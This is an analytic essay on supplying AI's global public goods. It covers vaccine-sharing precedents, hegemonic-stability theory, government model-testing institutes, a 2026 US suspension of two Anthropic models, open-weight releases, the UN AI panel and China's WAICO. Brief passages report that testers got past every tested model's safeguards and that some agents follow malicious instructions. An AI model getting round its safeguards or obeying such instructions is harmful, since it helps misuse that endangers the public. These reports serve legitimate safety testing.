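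An agency could reserve computing power from several companies, in several countries, before a crisis. COVAX's experience suggests that the agency would need the money in advance, and that a contract with a company is worth little if the company's government can block the delivery. Slow internet connections and a shortage of trained staff could also delay a model's use after it arrived, just as some countries struggled to get vaccines from the airport to the clinic.

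### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members tried to do better in the next pandemic by agreeing in advance on how to share. Under the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, which companies need to develop vaccines, tests and treatments. In return, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of what they produced during a pandemic. They would donate at least half of that, and WHO could buy the rest at affordable prices.

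Poorer countries have some bargaining power because a new disease may appear on their territory first. Indonesia used this power in 2007, when it stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO and complained that companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011, WHO's members agreed on a system for influenza under which manufacturers promise part of their future pandemic vaccines. Wiaterek and Snoeij still judge that benefit sharing in health has usually been unfair, because countries that supply genetic material often get little in return.

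It is harder to say what most poor countries could withhold from AI developers. Some have minerals, cheap electricity or many future customers, but few have anything a developer needs as urgently as a vaccine maker needs a sample of a new virus. Poor countries may have to rely more on rich countries' interest in preventing misuse. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* compares preventing misuse with laboratory safety, where an accident in a poor country can also threaten rich ones.

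The agreement does not yet oblige anyone to share anything. WHO's members left the details of the exchange to an annex, which they hoped to finish by May 2026, and countries cannot sign the agreement until the World Health Assembly adopts it. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. WHO's tobacco treaty needed only 40 ratifications and took 21 months to come into force. At that pace, the Pandemic Agreement would not take effect before 2028, even if the annex were finished on time. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, took no part in adopting the agreement and left WHO in January 2026.

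## Who supplies these goods now, without a world authority

Some of AI's public goods exist even though no treaty obliges anyone to supply them. A few governments test new models and publish some of their findings, companies give away models and research, and the UN and China have each set up bodies open to every state.

### When one country pays for everyone

In *The World in Depression* (1973), Charles Kindleberger argued that the world economy needs a single country to pay for stability that benefits the rest. In his account, Britain did this before the First World War by buying other countries' goods in bad times, lending abroad and supplying cash in a panic. By 1929 Britain could no longer afford to do this, and the United States could but would not. The United States raised its tariffs in 1930, and the slump got worse.

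In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough from a good to pay its whole cost alone. Suppose a new safety test is worth $3 billion to the world, and each country benefits in proportion to its share of the world economy. The United States, with about 26%, would gain $780 million, China $510 million and Britain about $90 million.

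| Cost of the test | Who would gain by paying for it alone |
|---|---|
| $60 million | The United States, China, Britain and several others |
| $300 million | The United States or China |
| $700 million | Only the United States |
| $2 billion | Nobody, though the world would gain $1 billion |

The theory therefore predicts that a country will willingly lead in supplying cheap goods, but that none will do so for very expensive ones. It also predicts that small countries will benefit from the arrangement. Olson and Richard Zeckhauser found in 1966 that NATO's larger members tended to spend a bigger share of their income on defence than the smaller ones, and called this the exploitation of the great by the small.

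Other scholars doubted that the world needs a single leader. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that institutions founded by a leader can outlast the leader's dominance, because they are easier to maintain than to replace. In 1985 Duncan Snidal argued that a small group of states might do the leader's job together. He added that a state strong enough to pay for a good alone may also be able to force other states to pay, which could leave them worse off. A leader that does pay for a good alone usually decides who gets it.

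### Model testing in Britain and the United States

Britain founded the first government institute for testing advanced AI in November 2023. Now called the AI Security Institute, it checks new models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before their release. In December 2025 it reported that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested, though this was getting harder. Its experts needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

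British taxpayers pay for this work, which the institute has said costs £66 million a year. If Britain's share of the benefits matches its share of the world economy, about 3%, the institute would be worth its cost to Britain alone if it brought the world a little over £2 billion a year in benefits. That seems plausible if it makes a serious attack even slightly less likely.

Other countries benefit without paying, because a company that fixes a flaw usually fixes it for customers everywhere. Anyone can also use Inspect, the institute's free testing software. The institute withholds some details from outsiders, partly because a full account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help criminals. The software is a public good, while the most sensitive results are a club good that the institute shares with developers and parts of government.

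The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. That is a fraction of what Britain paid, although by Olson's reasoning the larger country should pay more. The comparison is a little unfair, since other American agencies also study AI, but it suggests that what a government expects to gain can matter more than the size of its economy.

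In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the centre and also gave it the job of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That September the centre reported that AI agents built on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. This is useful for any government choosing a model. But the American government wants to sell American AI, so it has an interest in the result, and buyers would be wise to seek a second opinion.

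Both institutes relied on voluntary agreements with companies, and either government could close its institute to save money. In November 2024, ten members, including Britain, the United States, Kenya and Singapore, launched a network of such institutes. In one joint exercise, they tested models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, work that no large country had much reason to fund alone.

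### The June 2026 suspension

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass a model's protections.

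Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. The directive had not ordered a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. The Free Press Journal reports that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could not cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans too. Its other models stayed available. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers got Fable 5 back on July 1, almost three weeks later.

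Access to a frontier model is a club good, but in this case Anthropic could easily exclude everyone and had no practical way to exclude only foreigners. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. If they start checking, the next order could cut off only non-Americans, who make up 96% of the world's people. A government could probably keep such an order in place more easily, because its own citizens would not be complaining.

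Kindleberger worried about a leading state that would not pay for public goods. With frontier AI, customers pay and companies are willing to sell, but the leading state can block the sale. India similarly blocked vaccine exports in 2021, when infections surged and doses were short at home. The United States had no such shortage when it issued its order, and the customers affected had no say in it.

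### What companies give away

Open models are much harder to take back. According to aicentral's *China Plants The Flag*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and planned to publish its weights on July 27. Moonshot described it as the largest open-weight system ever built. The company pays for the training, and users pay to run the model.

Running the largest open models is expensive. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. If each parameter takes up one byte, the model fills 2,800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so loading the model takes at least 35 chips. At $30,000 each, they would cost more than $1 million, not including electricity. Smaller open models run on a laptop, and companies rent out the larger ones, but a ministry in a poor country may be unable to run the best open model on its own, even if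 it has the right to use it.

Licences can also exclude people. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025, the licence gave no rights in them to people or companies based in the EU. Europeans could easily obtain the files, but companies based there could not legally build products on them.

Companies have commercial reasons to give models away. A free model can attract engineers, help sell cloud services and force competitors to cut their prices, but those reasons can disappear. In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to release openly. China has also been considering limits on foreign access to some of its advanced models, according to Outlook Business' *China Or US?*.

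If developers stopped publishing open models, the ones people had already downloaded would keep working but would soon be out of date. If the best open model was four months behind the best closed one when releases stopped, it would be 16 months behind a year later. A country that relies on open models can therefore keep using the one it has, but has no guarantee of getting newer ones.

Published safety research stays useful longer, because a method for testing one model often works on its successors. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that uses AI to look for bad behaviour in other models. Britain's institute had already used an early version. But companies still choose what to publish, and outsiders cannot tell how many unfavourable results they withhold.

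### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN supplies scientific advice and a place to meet. General Assembly resolution 79/325, of August 26, 2025, set the terms for two new bodies, both limited to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, with no more than two from any country, who serve as individuals rather than as delegates. They review existing research and report every year, without telling governments which policies to adopt. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies and others.

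The General Assembly approved the Panel's members on February 12, 2026, by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the United States "strongly" objected, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The Panel nevertheless includes two Americans.

The Panel completed its preliminary report in July and published a shorter brief in September. In the report's summary, the Panel promises to weigh the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. It thinks AI could bring enormous benefits, including for health and development, if people introduce it thoughtfully. The Dialogue held its first session in July.

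A scientific assessment is close to a best-shot good, since one sound report can serve every government. It probably helps countries with few AI experts of their own the most.

Funding is less secure, because neither body can tax or bill anyone and both depend on the UN's budget and on donations. The United States is supposed to pay 22% of the UN's regular budget, and at the start of 2026 it owed about $2.2 billion. A state that voted against the Panel can therefore still weaken it by paying late.

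Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has little hope for either body. He writes that the UN's initiatives cannot produce binding rules on AI and that nobody there is discussing a treaty. He may be too pessimistic. The UN's climate panel, which also doesn't tell governments what to do, published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed the Framework Convention two years later. But that convention did not make any country cut emissions, so the precedent is only mildly encouraging.

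### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine states signed an agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China had proposed the organization a year earlier, and its headquarters will be in Shanghai.

According to Magliveras's article-by-article reading of the agreement, WAICO is supposed to make AI available to all, narrow the gap between countries, and address AI's risks collectively. It would match members that need AI with members that can supply it, help train people, coordinate technical standards and encourage open-source work. It deals only with civilian AI. Its two organs are a Council of the members and a Secretariat, and it has no inspectors, so it resembles only the part of the IAEA that shares technology.

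The Council can meet once two-thirds of its members attend. It decides by consensus if possible, and otherwise by two-thirds of those present and voting. With 29 members, the quorum is 20. Magliveras says 13 votes would then be enough, but two-thirds of 20 is 13.3, so a decision would need 14 unless somebody abstains. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, and 18 votes could carry a decision. Magliveras mentions no veto and no extra votes for large countries, so under the rules China could lose a vote. In practice, few members are likely to vote against China, which hosts the organisation and makes the best models on offer.

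The WAICO agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it, while the Pandemic Agreement needs 60. Magliveras worries that WAICO could begin with only three members. Two would then make a quorum, and one vote might settle a question. A low threshold does less harm here than it would in a treaty that requires restraint, because three countries can run a useful training course without waiting for the rest. China's legislature had ratified the agreement by November 11, and a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was taking the lead in ratifying it (Mchunu 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*).

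WAICO's members will pay annual dues on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which has ten classes of contributor and an extra one for the least developed countries. The top class has traditionally paid 50 units and the poorest countries half a unit, a ratio of 100 to 1. If WAICO kept that ratio and its poorest members could afford $20,000 a year, those in the top class would each owe only $2 million. On the UN's own scale, by comparison, China pays about 20,000 times as much as the smallest contributors.

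WAICO would therefore need other income to do anything on a large scale. It may charge for projects and accept gifts from governments, companies and individuals, if the Council approves and the gifts do not distort its purposes. China is the most likely large donor, and the Council would find it hard to turn down China's gifts. A member can leave with a year's notice but still owes any unpaid dues.

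Any state may apply to join Waico. Twelve of its 29 founders are in Asia and ten in Africa, and the rest include Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Serbia, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). None of the 29 belongs to the G7 or the EU, according to The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam sent representatives to a signing on July 31, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 38 signatories by mid-August.

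Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that at WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, Iran's delegates asked for a department of AI ethics and for fair, affordable access to computing power and models. They also condemned the military use of AI, which falls outside WAICO's remit. Many members probably hope for the same things Iran requested, but a summit proposal does not fund computing power.

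### What China is offering

China's most specific promises come from its own government and do not depend on WAICO. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars for people from developing countries over five years. China will also set up cooperation centres with six regional and political groupings, including the African Union and the BRICS countries, and let 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system, MAZU.

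The ministry calls such help "international public goods", but a place on a course is a private good by the economists' definition. The 5,000 places come to 1,000 a year, or about eight for each of some 130 developing countries. That is a modest number, though eight trained officials could help a small ministry considerably.

MAZU comes closer to being a public good. China can deny a country the system, but once a government broadcasts a flood warning, everyone in the area can use it. The benefit would last as long as China kept the system running, or longer if the 30 countries learned to run it themselves.

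### Three governments' positions

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Five months later the United States voted against the UN panel. It opposes global bodies with authority but still cooperates with other governments. It leads Pax Silica, a partnership launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips and minerals. In June 2026, 35 governments signed an American statement on AI cooperation, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*.

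China presents WAICO as a supplement to the UN. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), relaying a report by the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes it as an attempt to shape the rules outside the UN system. It could be both, since China can use the organisation to agree a position with friendly states and then take that position to the UN.

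China's broader principle is "digital sovereignty", each country's right to choose its own path in digital technology. Stanciuc notes that China set this out in a position paper for a UN meeting in July. The principle appeals to governments that dislike depending on American companies. It also gives any state a reason to refuse foreign inspectors, so WAICO would find it hard to check on its members if it took the principle seriously.

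The two leading powers, the United States and China, have also begun to deal with each other directly. They agreed to hold talks on AI after Trump visited Beijing in May, Fortune (2026) reports. Trump's meeting with Xi in September led to an AI dialogue, which the two sides announced on September 26, according to The Business Times. The dialogue isn't binding, but if the greatest danger comes from a few developers in two countries, talks between those two could do more to reduce it than an organisation of 38 countries that includes only one of them.

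On November 30, 2026, the British Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and plans to use the position to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

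### Duplication, competition and clubs

The new bodies overlap less than their names suggest. The testing institutes examine models, the UN panel reviews research, and WAICO mainly works on access and training. A study cited by aicentral compared WAICO with 15 existing AI bodies and found that none of the eight Western or like-minded ones put development at the centre of its work.

Duplication is clearest in scientific assessment. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Britain helped to start and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads, reviews the evidence on advanced AI with more than 100 contributors. A UN panel, whose members the General Assembly approved, does similar work. Having both can be useful, even though the weaker report would be a waste of money under a strict best-shot rule, where only the best one counts. A report helps only if governments believe it, and a minister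 who distrusts a review that began in Britain may accept the same finding from the UN. The extra cost is tiny compared with what companies spend on AI.

Rivalry can also increase supply. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union proposed the worldwide campaign against smallpox and donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States later also became a major supporter. Both had other motives, but the vaccine protected people whichever country sent it. Something similar may have happened with open models. Soon after DeepSeek released a strong open model in January 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, and that August the company published its first open language models in more than five years.

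Competition between governments for goodwill works best for supplying things they can give away, such as training, weather warnings and cheap models. A government gains little goodwill by quietly making its own laboratories slow down. Competition to give away more capable models could even add to the danger, because it would reward the government that released the most.

The United States may not let other countries accept both sides' offers. Outlook Business describes a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that signed the June statement. The letter tells them to "choose deliberately" and warns that members of Pax Silica cannot also belong to rival initiatives. Kazakhstan, the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO, would be the first to face this pressure. Reuters, which obtained the draft, could not establish when it would be sent. The department declined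 to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked" documents.

Such a split mostly limits countries' choice of supplier for chips and investment, but it does more harm to the sharing of safety information. If seventy countries all warned one another about AI incidents, there would be 2,415 pairs in contact. If they divided into two clubs of 35 that did not talk to each other, there would be 1,190, less than half as many. A flaw that one club found could go on harming people in the other, which might well be using the same open model.

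Most countries have not yet joined either group. Even if no country belonged to both, the 35 governments and WAICO's 38 signatories would total 73, leaving at least 120 UN members in neither. Kenya is a founding member of WAICO and also belongs to the network of testing institutes that Britain and the United States helped to start. The G20 includes the United States and China as well as Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, all four of which signed the WAICO agreement, so Britain will host both camps in 2027. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block any sentence it saw as global governance.
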